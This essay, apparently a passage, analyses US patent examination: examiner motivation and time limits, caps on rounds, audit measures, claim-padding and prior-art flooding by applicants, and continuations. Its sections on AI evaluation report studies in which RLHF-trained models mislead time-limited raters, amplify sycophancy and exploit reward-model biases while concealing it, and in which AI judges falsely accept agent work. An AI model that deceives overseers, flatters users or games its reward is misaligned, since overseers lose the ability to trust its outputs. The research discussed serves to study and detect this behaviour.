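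The estimate of false rejections also depends more on the model, because the 40 statistics include the share of granted patents with an invalid claim but no comparable figure for abandoned applications.

### Motivation or time?

Grant rates vary widely between examiners, and 80 percent of that variation is among examiners of similar seniority in the same technology center. These centers are broad, so part of the variation may come from differences in subject matter. Matcham and Schankerman attribute much of the rest to large differences in motivation between examiners. They also estimate that senior examiners are less motivated than junior ones, and suggest that examiners become jaded with experience.

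The promotion evidence suggests another explanation, which is that examiners may lack time. Senior examiners get fewer hours per application, but the model has no variable for hours of search. It assumes that less motivated examiners search less thoroughly and so see claims as further from earlier work than they are. If senior examiners miss documents because they are short of time, this will appear in the model as low motivation. The estimates can't distinguish between the two explanations, which call for different remedies.

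The same assumption affects the most dramatic result in the draft. When Matcham and Schankerman cut every examiner's motivation to 15 percent of its estimated level, the share of granted patents with an invalid claim rises from 19 to 89 percent. Part of the increase comes from examiners who no longer mind granting bad claims. But the cut also makes examiners worse at judging distance, because the model's assumption about how motivation affects search sets an examiner's average overestimate at 1 divided by their motivation. The average overestimate rises from 2 to 13 percent for a typical junior examiner and from about 3 to 23 percent for a typical senior one.

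By contrast, removing all work credits after the first round changes almost nothing in the simulation. The simulation can't rule out harm from production targets, though, because it follows one application at a time and leaves out the examiner's other pending cases, through which a quota has its effect.

### Limiting the rounds

The United States sets no limit on how many times an applicant can come back after a rejection. Matcham and Schankerman simulated three limits, along with a fee of $50,000 for each extra round. A limit of two rounds would amount to abolishing the request for continued examination, and with one round the examiner's first decision would be final. These are the results from the 2023 draft:

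| Rule | Inventors who don't apply | Average padding | Average rounds | Granted patents with an invalid claim | Abandoned applications with a valid claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.3% | 8.0% | 2.5 | 18.8% | 36.5% |
| $50,000 fee per round | 12.2% | 5.9% | 2.4 | 17.7% | 39.8% |
| Three rounds | 27.2% | 3.6% | 2.1 | 15.9% | 49.2% |
| Two rounds | 51.1% | 0.8% | 1.6 | 11.9% | 56.1% |
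| One round | 79.6% | −2.3% | 1.0 | 0.5% | 91.7% |
| Motivation cut to 15% | 3.9% | 8.0% | 2.1 | 89.3% | 22.4% |

Every rule that reduces one kind of error increases the other. When applicants have fewer chances to amend, they pad their claims less and fewer bad claims are granted, but more applications fail despite containing a valid claim.

The $50,000 fee deters few applicants, because the invention in a median application would earn about $130,000 in its first year. An applicant can also avoid the fee by filing, waiting for the first decision and then giving up. The fee would have to be about $600,000 per round to reduce the average number of rounds as much as a two-round limit would.

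The 91.7 percent in the one-round row applies to very few inventors. Out of 100 inventors, about 80 never apply. Examiners grant 98.4 percent of the other 20 applications, so only about a third of one application is abandoned. Nearly all the harm to inventors comes from the 80 applications that are never filed, which do not appear in either error column.

The number of inventors who stay out is surprising, because the model lets applicants claim *less* than their invention justifies. The umbrella's inventor could file at once with *p* = 0.79. The claim would have a distance of 0.51, pass without amendment, and keep about four-fifths of its honest value. Yet the simulated applicants understate their claims by only 2.3 percent on average. Real inventors with a single chance would probably draft narrower claims, and then fewer than 80 percent would give up.

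### Why the strictest limit looks cheapest

Matcham and Schankerman compared the rules by converting each one's effects into dollars. False grants raise prices and lead to lawsuits. False rejections leave some inventions undeveloped, because inventors expect to lose claims they deserve. Both costs are net of benefits, since a false grant can also encourage someone to invent, and a false rejection spares customers a royalty. The third cost is the office's work and the legal fees applicants pay to amend their claims. The table gives the 2023 draft's estimates in billions of 2023 dollars a year.

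| Rule | Process | False grants | False rejections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 17.6 | 6.4 | 1.5 | 25.5 |
| $50,000 fee per round | 15.1 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 27.5 |
| Three rounds | 10.2 | 4.9 | 10.1 | 25.1 |
| Two rounds | 4.7 | 2.9 | 15.6 | 23.1 |
| One round | 0.7 | 0.0 | 13.4 | 14.1 |
| Motivation cut to 15% | 15.0 | 25.8 | 2.3 | 43.0 |

A one-round limit lowers the total cost by 45 percent, entirely because it removes almost $17 billion in process costs. The combined cost of the two kinds of error rises from $7.9 billion in the baseline to $13.4 billion. Most of the process savings are lawyers' fees, since the office spends only about $4,100 per application, or some $2 billion a year for half a million applications.

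The result also depends on Matcham and Schankerman's assumption that a patent adds only 10 percent to an invention's private value. Take an invention that would be worth $1 million to its owner without a patent and $1.1 million with one. Losing the prospect of a patent stops the project only if it would cost between $1 million and $1.1 million to develop. A cheaper project would go ahead anyway, and a more expensive one wouldn't be worth starting even with a patent. Most inventors can therefore stop applying for patents while most inventions still get developed.

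A 10 percent premium may be reasonable as an average, but the model applies it to every invention, which Matcham and Schankerman call a strong assumption. A drug that is expensive to test and cheap to copy could depend almost completely on its patent. Matcham and Schankerman report alternative results with a premium of 5 percent or the original 10, but no results for a higher premium.

The model's assumptions keep the social cost of false grants low. Royalties on a bad patent count as a transfer from one party to another, so the only loss they cause is the sales lost because of the higher price. With the draft's figures for royalties and demand, $100 of royalties produces a social loss of $1.61. Lawsuits add to this loss, but the model is built on the assumption that only the most valuable tenth of patents are worth fighting over.

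It is also strange that the cost of false rejections falls from $15.6 billion with two rounds to $13.4 billion with one, although many more inventors stay out. This may be because the draft counts an undeveloped idea as a cost of false rejection only if the inventor would have gone ahead if able to keep every claim that was valid at the point of abandonment. A claim that needs two rounds of narrowing is still invalid after one, so an inventor who gives up for that reason appears to drop out of the count. If so, the 45 percent saving is too large.

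Finally, the model omits continuations, which could let an applicant get around a one-round limit by refiling a rejected invention as a new application. The simulations are good evidence that limiting rounds reduces padding and false grants, but also that fewer valid claims are granted. They are much weaker evidence that a one-round system would be better overall.

### Other ways to decide what was correct

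The USPTO's own audits produce better-looking numbers. In fiscal 2023, the share of examiners' decisions that complied with each of the four patentability requirements ranged from 92 to 98 percent, but only 84 percent complied with all four. This gap is about what we would expect if the failures mostly affect different decisions. For instance, rates of 92, 95, 97 and 98 percent multiply to 83 percent. The combined figure is more useful because an applicant or competitor needs the whole decision to be right, and about one decision in six contains at least one error.

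In an audit, a second reviewer inside the office judges whether the examiner's decision was correct. If both miss the same document, the decision counts as compliant. The audits also cover rejections, so the 84 percent figure is not an estimate of how many patents are valid.

Another approach is to follow the same invention through several patent offices. In the sample that Frakes and Wasserman used to judge the quality of extra patents, 44 percent of US patents also won approval in both Europe and Japan. This test is demanding because it counts a US grant as correct only if both foreign offices approved the patent too. If the two offices decided independently and each approved about 66 percent of the US patents, both would approve only 44 percent. An application can also fail abroad because the applicant loses interest in that market.

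To tell whether a patent office is lenient or inconsistent, we need to know which applications each office refused. If the US office has a lower bar than the others, it will grant many inventions that they refuse but almost never refuse one that they grant. If it applies its own standard inconsistently, it will also refuse some that they grant. A sample of US patents includes only applications that the US office granted, so we can't use it to distinguish leniency from inconsistency or to find applications that the US office wrongly rejected.

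In *Patent Screening, Innovation and Welfare*, Schankerman and Schuett judge a patent by whether the invention would have been developed without it. Schankerman's example in the podcast is Amazon's patent on one-click ordering. The feature was clearly useful, but if Amazon would have built it anyway, the patent imposed costs on everyone else with no benefit in return. By this standard, a patent can meet every legal requirement and still be a false grant. Based on their simulations, Schankerman and Schuett call US screening "highly imperfect", whereas Matcham and Schankerman call it "moderately effective".

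These findings are compatible because the first measures patents against what society needs and the second measures them against the rules examiners must apply. Royal Holloway's *Patent Examination Is More Effective than the Policy Debate Seems to Suggest* likewise leaves open whether the courts have set the right rules.

| Measure | What counts as correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Matcham and Schankerman, 2023 draft | Every independent claim in the patent is as far from earlier claims as the strictest examiner would require | 81% of granted patents |
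| USPTO audits, fiscal 2023 | A second reviewer finds the decision compliant on all four requirements | 84% of decisions |
| Frakes and Wasserman's foreign comparison | The European and Japanese offices both grant a patent too | 44% of US patents with applications at both |

The first two figures are close only by coincidence. A defender of the patent office could quote 98 percent and a critic could quote 44 percent, and both numbers would be correct.

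### Acceptance rates and rejected work in AI evaluation

If an AI developer reports only that reviewers accepted 70 percent of a model's outputs, readers learn little about how accurately the reviewers judged them. Suppose 60 of 100 outputs are good and two reviewers each accept 70. A careful reviewer might accept all 60 good outputs and 10 bad ones. A reviewer who chooses at random would, on average, accept 42 good outputs and 28 bad ones, and reject 18 good ones.

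Changes in the grant rate are just as ambiguous. In Matcham and Schankerman's simulations, a one-round limit raises the share of applications granted in the first round from 11.5 to 98.4 percent, because only inventors with strong claims still apply, and almost none of the patents contain an invalid claim. The share also rises, to 30.2 percent, when examiners stop caring, but then nearly nine in ten patents contain an invalid claim. Similarly, if reviewers accept more of an AI's outputs after a round of training, the outputs may have improved or the reviewers may have become easier to satisfy.

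About 70 percent of the patent applications in Matcham and Schankerman's data ended in a patent, but usually with much narrower claims than the applicant first wrote. An acceptance rate doesn't measure that narrowing, so it can make a useful reviewer seem to approve work without checking it. Keeping the first version of each AI output along with the accepted one helps show what the reviewer changed.

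The error rate also depends on what counts as one output. If errors are independent, a reviewer who wrongly accepts 7 percent of statements would let at least one false statement through in 97 percent of 50-statement reports. Developers should therefore say whether an error rate applies to statements or to whole reports.

False rejections need a separate search because good outputs that get rejected usually disappear without anyone complaining, while bad outputs that get accepted may eventually cause a visible failure. Phillips and Schankerman likewise note that people can name a patent that the office should have refused but not an invention that it failed to protect. A developer, however, can look through the discarded work. If 18 percent of rejected outputs are good, a second, more thorough review of 100 of them, chosen at random, would measure that share to within about 8 percentage points.

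Even that would miss outputs the model has stopped producing. If reviewers tend to reject correct but unfamiliar arguments, training on their verdicts may teach the model to avoid such arguments, much as the inventors in the simulation stop applying. The reviewers would then reject less work and appear to be improving. To check whether they are, a developer could add unfamiliar arguments known to be correct to the review queue and count how many the reviewers reject.

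## How applicants take advantage of limited review time

Patent attorneys know roughly how much time an examiner has, and examiners suspect some of them of planning around it. Examiners complained in both GAO's focus groups and the patent office's surveys of more than 700 randomly selected examiners that some applicants start with claims too broad to reveal the invention, rewrite them once most of the examiner's time is gone, or submit more prior art than the examiner can read. Examiners can only guess at the motives, and each practice also has an innocent explanation.

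### Opening claims that hide the invention

Suppose the umbrella's inventor had first claimed "a portable cover with an electrical component". Heated tents and car covers with alarms fit that description, so the examiner could within minutes find a document that defeats the claim. But the examiner would still have to write the rejection, and a search for heated tents wouldn't find anything about lamps in handles. The examiner would spend most of the available time on a claim that the inventor may never have expected to keep.

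In a survey from late fiscal 2023, examiners described applicants filing initial claims "so broad they obscure the purported invention", then amending them heavily after the first office action. The examiners thought applicants did this to "force an allowance". In surveys from 2021 to 2023, examiners also complained that claims were unclear and too numerous.

Patent office officials acknowledged the practice to GAO but gave a commercial reason for it. Applicants often don't know at filing whether an invention will sell, so they spend little on drafting the first claims. Once the invention looks valuable, they have a reason to pay for better ones. This explanation is plausible, and Matcham and Schankerman's estimate that the average claim is only 8 percent too broad suggests that most applicants aren't hiding much. But a claim can be obscure without being much too broad, and it takes the examiner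 just as long to work through whatever the applicant's reason.

Evidence from Japan suggests that some applicants claim too much because they haven't looked closely at earlier work. In September 2002 Japan began requiring applicants to disclose relevant prior art. One document was usually enough, and there was no penalty for choosing a poor one. Kadowaki, Nagaoka and Maeda (2025), in *Applicant Prior Art Disclosure and Examination Performance*, studied 1.8 million applications filed between 1997 and 2007. The share that disclosed nothing fell from 56 percent to 9.5 percent. Better disclosure led to narrower initial claims and fewer amendments before grant. The improvement probably came from applicants who had not checked earlier work, since anyone determined to hide relevant prior art could have named one harmless document and kept their claims as broad as before.

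### Rewriting the claims when little time is left

The patent office gives examiners more work credit for the first office action (1.25 counts) than for a later one (at most 0.5) because it wants the first to be thorough. An examiner earns 2 counts in total for a first-round grant, so one with 20 hours per application has about 12.5 hours for the first action and at most 5 for the next.

The schedule works if the claims stay much the same. If the applicant replaces them, the examiner has to start again with less than half the time. One examiner in GAO's focus groups said that applicants "rewrite the entire claim set" and that the four hours allowed for a final rejection were not enough to re-examine it. Another said that some amended applications were essentially new ones, which took as much work as the originals for much less credit.

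We can use the earlier search model to estimate the possible damage. Suppose the examiner spends 40 percent of the time searching, or 5 hours before the first action and 2 hours after it. Suppose also that 8 hours of searching would miss 10 percent of flaws. If the key feature is in the claims from the start, the examiner has 7 hours to look for earlier examples of it and misses 13 percent of flaws. If the applicant adds the feature after the first action, the examiner has only 2 hours and misses 56 percent.

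Applicants can only amend their claims using what the original description contains, and a thorough examiner will already have searched for some of those features. But a description may mention dozens of features, and the examiner has to guess which ones the applicant will fall back on.

Applicants are also supposed to rewrite claims that were too broad. An applicant who learns of an earlier document only from the first office action may legitimately need to change a great deal. Heavy rewriting is also risky for the applicant, because the examiner can raise any new objection it prompts in a final rejection, and the applicant then has to pay for another round.

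GAO heard this complaint in only some of its six focus groups, and nobody seems to have measured how often applicants time their amendments deliberately. Researchers could test for this using the near-random assignment of applications to examiners within an art unit. If applicants amend more heavily when assigned a senior examiner, who has fewer hours per application, they are probably responding to the time limit. The commercial explanation looks more likely if they amend just as much with a junior examiner.

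### Long lists of prior art

US applicants submit the prior art they know of in an *information disclosure statement*. Examiners told GAO that some applicants list large numbers of patents knowing that nobody will have time to read them all, so a document that could defeat the claim may be listed among hundreds that couldn't.

The patent office has tested how examiners deal with these lists. The 36 experienced examiners in its research unit first answered 236 surveys between March and May 2024. When an application had more than 100 references, reviewing them took less than an hour in about 29 percent of cases and three to four hours in about 41 percent. Reviewing 100 references in an hour leaves 36 seconds for each, and four hours is about a third of the time for the first office action.

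Review time therefore did not depend only on the length of the list. Some long lists may be easy, for instance because the examiner already knows most of the documents. Some examiners may also have skimmed. We can't tell which from the times alone, because an examiner who gives up after 50 minutes has the same recorded time as one who finishes in 50 minutes.

In a second test, from May to July 2024, one group of examiners searched for prior art before reading the applicant's list. The other group read the list only after deciding whether the invention deserved a patent. In preliminary results, about 93 percent of this second group left their first office action unchanged after reading the list. GAO does not give the group's size, but if the unit split evenly, the remaining 7 percent could be a single examiner.

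### Useless, redundant or too costly to read

The 93 percent figure has at least three possible explanations. The lists may contain nothing that matters, they may contain important documents that the examiner's own search also finds, or they may contain an important document that the examiner misses for lack of time. Examiners are also reluctant to rewrite a decision they have just written, which would raise the figure in all three cases.

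An older study, *Do applicant patent citations matter?* (Cotropia, Lemley and Sampat, 2013), supports the same conclusion. It examined the files of more than a thousand patents and found that examiners rarely based a rejection on documents the applicant had supplied. According to Patently-O's summary of a draft of the study, *Examiners Ignore Applicant-Submitted Prior Art* (2010), applicants supplied 74 percent of the references cited on these patents but only 13 percent of those that examiners used in rejections, so a reference from the examiner was about 19 times as likely to support a rejection as one from the applicant. Much of that gap is because examiners mostly cite documents they intend to use.

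(The 74 percent may look inconsistent with Frakes and Wasserman's finding that examiners supply 55 percent of the citations on the average patent. The likely reason is that a few patents with enormous lists dominate any total, while an average across patents gives each one equal weight.)

In the draft, examiners made little use of applicants' references even when there were few of them, which is evidence against the idea that long lists work by burying important documents. They also made little use of the references when the applicant included a European search report that marked particular documents as damaging. Irrelevance doesn't explain this well, because another examiner had already picked those documents out, although the European claims may have been different.

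There are good reasons why an applicant's references might rarely defeat a claim. A competent attorney writes the claim to avoid the prior art the applicant knows about. Patently-O adds that some relevant documents are found only after filing, and that later amendments can make the applicant's original references less relevant. The study also covers only patents that issued, so it leaves out any application that the applicant's own references defeated. In Managing IP's *Examiners' union criticises Lemley study*, the president of the examiners' union said the researchers should have asked whether the examiners' documents were as good as the applicants' or better. That comparison would help show whether the applicants' references were redundant or examiners neglected them.

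The Japanese reform is the best evidence that disclosure can help. The share of examiners' citations that applicants had already named rose only from about 5 to 8 percent, yet better disclosure sped up grants and reduced later challenges to patents. Examiners also used more prior art in total, so they did not simply search less. But disclosed documents that examiners didn't use slowed the process. Kadowaki and colleagues found that the benefit outweighed this delay, but applicants in that system typically added only about one document each. The delay could easily exceed the benefit if an applicant listed 200.

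The evidence that long lists waste time is stronger than the evidence that they hide documents that would defeat a claim. The patent office could test the second possibility by taking a document known to defeat a claim and adding it to lists of 10, 50 and 200 references. If examiners catch it less often in the longer lists, then length does hide documents, but if they miss it just as often in the short ones, they aren't reading the lists.

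### Why lawyers cite too much

Patent office officials told GAO that applicants may submit long lists of prior art because they fear being accused of hiding something. If a court finds that an applicant concealed prior art to deceive the office, it can refuse to enforce the patent. Applicants had little reason to take that risk by leaving a document out, because adding one cost almost nothing before the office introduced additional fees for large filings. McDonnell Boehnen Hulbert & Berghoff's *USPTO Institutes Additional Fees for Large Information Disclosure Statement Filings* describes "when in doubt, cite it" as law firms' traditional advice.

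The law requires less than this. USPTO's *Setting and Adjusting Patent Fees During Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) states that applicants have no duty to submit marginal documents or ones that repeat what the office already has. The federal appeals court for patents applies an even less demanding test, asking whether the office would have refused the claim had it known of the missing document. Burying a document may not protect the patent. National Law Review reports recent decisions in which a patent was still vulnerable to a disclosed reference because the examiner did not seem to have seriously considered it.

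Since January 19, 2025, the office has charged applicants for long lists. The fee is $200 when an application's total passes 50 items, $500 when it passes 100 and $800 when it passes 200. A request for continued examination does not reset the count, but a continuation does. About 13 percent of applications exceed 50 items, and 4 percent exceed 200.

The office estimates that large lists cost $10 million a year, according to Sterne Kessler's *New Information Disclosure Statement Fees Apply to Reexamination and Reissue*. Spread over 13 percent of about 527,000 applications, that is roughly $150 per list. At the office's average cost of $6,165 for filing, search and examination, $150 pays for about half an hour. That is much less than the three to four hours that many long lists took in the 2024 test. Examiners may read the lists less carefully in everyday work, or the office may be counting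 only part of the cost.

The fees are small for anyone who values the patent. A list of 201 documents costs less than $4 per document, and an attorney would probably charge more than that to decide whether to drop each one. The fees may discourage people who submit everything out of habit, but they will hardly deter someone trying to overwhelm the examiner.

### AI models trained on a rater's approval

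AI developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers then train the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. The raters are the overseers, and training reinforces whatever wins their approval, whether or not it is correct.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how RLHF affects the judgments of raters with limited time. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write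 and run their own tests. The raters earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

The researchers tried two reward signals on the reading task, one based on general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on judgments of answers to this kind of question. For programming, the reward depended on passing two simple tests, similar to those raters wrote in a pilot study.

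| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training made the outputs more convincing but hardly more correct. With the task-specific reward, the raters did worse than chance. They kept up their effort, using the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The incorrect programs had also become harder to read. One program passed every test the rater wrote but only 27 percent of the full set.

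The time limits stayed the same throughout, so the experiment measures the effect of training rather than of time pressure. In the search model, cutting a ten-minute review to six minutes would raise missed flaws from 30 to 48 percent. By that rough measure, training on approval reduced the programming raters' accuracy about as much as taking away four minutes of review would have. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time, so we don't know whether four more minutes would have restored the raters' accuracy.

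### The dispute over the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the training code and found that it had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions no longer had enough text to determine the answer. The reward model didn't see the story at all. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its score only by sounding right.

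They then repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, with no sign that the model was gaming the reward. When they used the newer model with the cut stories, accuracy stayed near chance, but the model still did not game the reward. The original result therefore seems to depend on the model or prompts as well as on the missing text. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human ratings or the task-specific version. They found milder cuts in the programming task and would be "somewhat surprised" if these explained most of the effect there.

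In a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the original researchers say such cuts are common in RLHF software. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long text.

That is a fair reason to limit the overseer, and the limit makes the setup more like patent examination. But it doesn't justify hiding the story from the model that had to answer. A patent applicant knows the invention, whereas this model mostly had no way to find the right answer. The reading results are best treated as evidence of what approval training does when a task is beyond the model, and they probably exaggerate its effect on tasks the model can do. The programming results are stronger, although they come from ten raters and a small model.

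### Evidence from newer models

Studies of newer systems mostly measure how often overseers make mistakes, without isolating the effect of RLHF. *OSReward* (2026) tested AI judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. On one set of tasks, 88 percent of the judges' errors were false acceptances. When a task ran past 16 steps, the rate of false acceptance rose from 20 to 37 percent, because the judge saw only the last five screenshots and could not confirm the earlier work. A judge can make this error even if the agent hides nothing, because the work is long and the review is short, as when a patent examiner has little time to read a long list of prior art.

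Errors by stronger models may also be harder to spot. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined incorrect programs that had passed weak tests. AI readers recognized the errors well in programs written by a small model. Two frontier models reading their own incorrect programs scored only 0.59 to 0.64, somewhat above chance. A stronger reader did better, but still scored far lower than readers did on the small model's programs. Because only two frontier models were tested, the paper treats this result as a reason for further study and not as a general law.

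Limited evidence can also lead human raters to reject responses that followed instructions. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read records of AI sessions and judged from the text alone whether the AI had actually followed instructions about how to work. By majority vote, they recognized none of the 15 responses that had. Their agreement with one another was barely better than chance, at 0.13 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The study was designed to make the task hard.

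### Tactics and habits

A language model can become misleading without planning to, unlike an applicant who floods an examiner with documents to hide one of them. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so flattering that, in an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it answered a user who felt like a god and a prophet with "That's incredibly powerful". OpenAI withdrew the update. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters tend to prefer answers that match a user's beliefs. Models learn that preference in training whether or not anyone intends it.

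Even a slight preference can turn into a strong habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes how a bias in the ratings tilts the reward and then the model's behavior. Under the usual RLHF objective, fully optimized, the odds of one kind of answer over another grow by a factor of

exp(*d*/*b*)

where *d* is its advantage in reward and *b* controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behavior. Suppose a model flatters the user in 10 percent of its answers, and flattery earns 0.2 more reward with *b* = 0.1. The odds rise by exp(2), or about 7.4 times, and the model ends up flattering the user in 45 percent of its answers.

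Researchers have also built models whose behavior is closer to a tactic. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model deliberately trained to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal that it does so. Such models are useful for testing detection methods, but a method that catches a planted deception may miss a habit that nobody trained on purpose. Wen and colleagues tested a detector based on a model's internal activity. In earlier research, a similar detector had identified a deliberately sabotaged model's incorrect programs almost perfectly, but theirs did little better than guessing on models trained with RLHF.

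Models can also give way too easily out of habit. According to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed models' answers in 4 to 11 percent of cases. The paper suggests that the models learned from RLHF to treat a challenge as a sign of error, though it did not examine their internals. An office action gives reasons, so an applicant who narrows a claim is responding to them. "Are you sure?" gives none, so a reviewer who gets a new answer this way learns very little about whether the first one was wrong.

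The remedies also differ. Penalties for concealment can deter an applicant who weighs the risk of getting caught, but correcting a habit learned from approval requires changing what training rewards. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the model misled raters far less often when it was wrong. Developers could find out which problem they have by telling a model that its reviewer has either two minutes or two hours and comparing the work it submits. If the model pads its answers only for the hurried reviewer, it is responding to the time limit, but if it pads them for both, it probably just learned to pad because training rewarded it.

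## Repeat filings and repeated attempts

Applicants whose claims fail can try again as often as they like. Righi, Cannito and Vladasel (2023), in *Continuing Patent Applications at the USPTO*, trace a common complaint about this to US law, under which an examiner can permanently dispose of an application only by allowing it. Even after allowance, the applicant can file more claims on the same invention.

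A request for continued examination (RCE) usually follows a rejection, while a continuation usually follows an allowance.

### Asking the same examiner again

An RCE returns the invention to an examiner who has usually rejected it twice. According to Frakes and Wasserman's *Does the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office Grant Too Many Bad Patents?* (2015), applicants use RCEs almost exclusively when the examiner has rejected every claim. From 2000 onward, RCEs made up close to three-quarters of the repeat filings in their data. Repeat filings of both kinds grew from 11 percent of applications in fiscal 1980 to 40 percent in fiscal 2012.

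An applicant can win this way without improving the claim, because shrinking work credits make each further rejection less attractive to the examiner. Critics call this wearing down the examiner. Righi and colleagues point out that the argument is about incentives and doesn't show that US patents are poor on average.

Delay may help the applicant too. *Understanding the Backlog Problems Associated with Requests for Continued Examination Practice*, an older article by Tu, describes examiners who have to relearn a case when they return to it one or two years after their last decision. An examiner who has forgotten why a claim looked doubtful could miss the problem the second time.

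Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests* (September 2026) reports that RCEs have recently "ballooned", partly because the office has cut its backlog of new applications. Examiners who issue more first decisions soon issue more final rejections, some of which lead to RCEs. The end of a pilot program may also have contributed. The program let applicants get a final rejection reconsidered without the cost and delay of an RCE, according to Juristat's *How Patent Prosecution Strategies and Behaviors Are Evolving Amidst a Changing USPTO*. It expired on December 14, 2024 (AIPLA, *Setting and Adjusting Patent & Trademark Fees During Fiscal Year 2025*, 2024).

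The rise makes the office's progress harder to judge. The backlog figures count only applications waiting for a first decision, so they leave out rejected applications that return as RCEs. The reported backlog can therefore shrink even as more rejected applications come back to examiners.

### Writing claims after the target is known

Suppose the description of the self-lighting umbrella mentions in passing that the handle's battery could charge a phone. The inventor gets a patent on the lamp and keeps a continuation pending. Five years later, a competitor's phone-charging umbrella sells well, and the inventor writes a new claim that covers it. If the original description supports the new claim, the claim keeps the original filing date, so the competitor's later product doesn't count as prior art against it.

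This is legal. In a 1988 case, a US appeals court saw nothing improper in writing claims to cover a competitor's product that the applicant's attorney had learned about while the application was pending.

Righi and Simcoe (2022), in *Patenting Inventions or Inventing Patents?*, measured how often applicants do something similar. They studied technical standards, the shared specifications that let phones, networks and other devices work together. Many standards bodies ask participants to disclose patents that a product following the standard might infringe. These standard-essential patents are valuable because every manufacturer that follows the standard may need a license. Once a standards body publishes a standard, applicants know exactly what a claim has to cover.

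Applicants file more continuations as an invention ages, whether or not a standard appears, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. Righi and Simcoe instead used a *difference-in-differences* design, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group of interest. They compared 5,487 applications from families that include a declared essential patent to 47,625 other applications. Each of the others was from the same quarter and had the same examiner as at least one of the 5,487.

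In an average quarter, 1.2 percent of the applications in the sample led to a continuation. Publishing the standard raised the quarterly probability of a continuation by 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points, or 80 to 121 percent, depending on the statistical controls.

The essential group had already begun to produce more continuations before publication, perhaps because participants could anticipate the final version from the drafts. Righi and Simcoe therefore also paired each essential application with one that had led to the same number of continuations up to that point. With this matching, the two groups followed similar trends until publication and diverged sharply afterward, with continuations in the essential group increasing by 88 to 96 percent.

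The association could be circular, because owners decide which patents to declare. A continuation written to match the standard could be the reason a family counts as essential. Righi and Simcoe repeated the analysis using only essential patents filed before publication, and the association held.

The increase was larger when the examiner was more lenient, as measured by their grant rate on other applications. Each standard deviation of leniency added 0.7 to 0.8 points. About three-quarters of continuations go to the examiner who handled the original application, so applicants often know who their examiner will be. Companies that earn most of their income from licensing responded most, with an increase of 1.9 to 3.5 points. Companies that sell products also responded strongly, possibly to protect themselves in licensing negotiations, but makers of components did not.

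Only a court can decide whether a late claim covers a standard, so the evidence that the strategy works is indirect. Patents filed after publication were 0.87 percentage points more likely to be litigated in a US district court, a 42 percent increase on a low base. Each year of delay added about 0.25 points. This doesn't prove that late claims cause lawsuits, because applicants probably put more work into claims on their most valuable inventions, which people sue over anyway.

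In one of those lawsuits, Wi-LAN, a licensing company, sued LG over a patent that it had filed in 2012 but that kept a 1999 date. LG argued that a wireless standard published in 2008 already described the invention. The court denied LG's motion because of the 1999 date, and the companies later signed a license.

Repeated attempts can succeed when an examiner makes a mistake, but a late claim can succeed without one, because it may be new and non-obvious as of the original filing date and fully supported by the description. More search time wouldn't stop such a claim. It harms people who read the original patent and designed a product to avoid its claims. A skilled reader could in principle predict every claim that a description supports, but many descriptions are vague, so competitors depend on the examiner to refuse claims that go beyond what the inventor disclosed.

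### Ordinary reasons for a continuation

Most applicants who file continuations aren't ambushing anyone. An inventor may not know at first which version of a technology will sell. A startup may need a quick, narrow patent to attract investors and refine its claims later, or a licensee may need coverage for a different use. A drug company may be unable to support a claim until it has run experiments that take years. Courts also change the law, and old documents turn up after filing. Righi and colleagues list all of these as legitimate uses, and find the most continuing applications per original filing in biotechnology, where products take a long time to reach the market. (Continuing applications include continuations and two related types, one that adds new material and one that splits off a separate invention.)

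The study covers 4.6 million original applications filed between late 2000 and 2018, most of which had no continuing applications. Rejections were only weakly associated with new filings, but applicants were much more likely to file again after an allowance. They seem to secure one patent and then keep the case open.

The same filing can serve a startup that is still learning what it has invented and a licensing company that is waiting for a target. The jump after allowance was larger for patents that built on scientific research, where uncertainty is high, and for companies that file patents mainly to assert them against others. The patent office can't tell from the timing alone which kind of applicant it is dealing with.

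The worst abuses of repeat filing ended about 25 years ago. US patents used to last 17 years from grant, and the patent office kept applications secret until they were granted. An applicant could prolong an application through a chain of continuations, then surprise an industry with a new patent. Since 1995 the term has generally been 20 years from the original filing date, and since 2000 the office has published most applications after 18 months.

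### Why the office may prefer to grant

Repeat filings affect the patent office as well as the examiner. Around 2010, an RCE cost the office about $1,700 to examine, but the fee for a large company was $810. The office made up such losses with fees it collected only on granted patents. These fees brought in more than half of its patent income. Frakes and Wasserman (2015) argue that an office short of money therefore has a reason to grant more patents. A grant brings in a fee and removes the need for an RCE, which slows the growth of the backlog.

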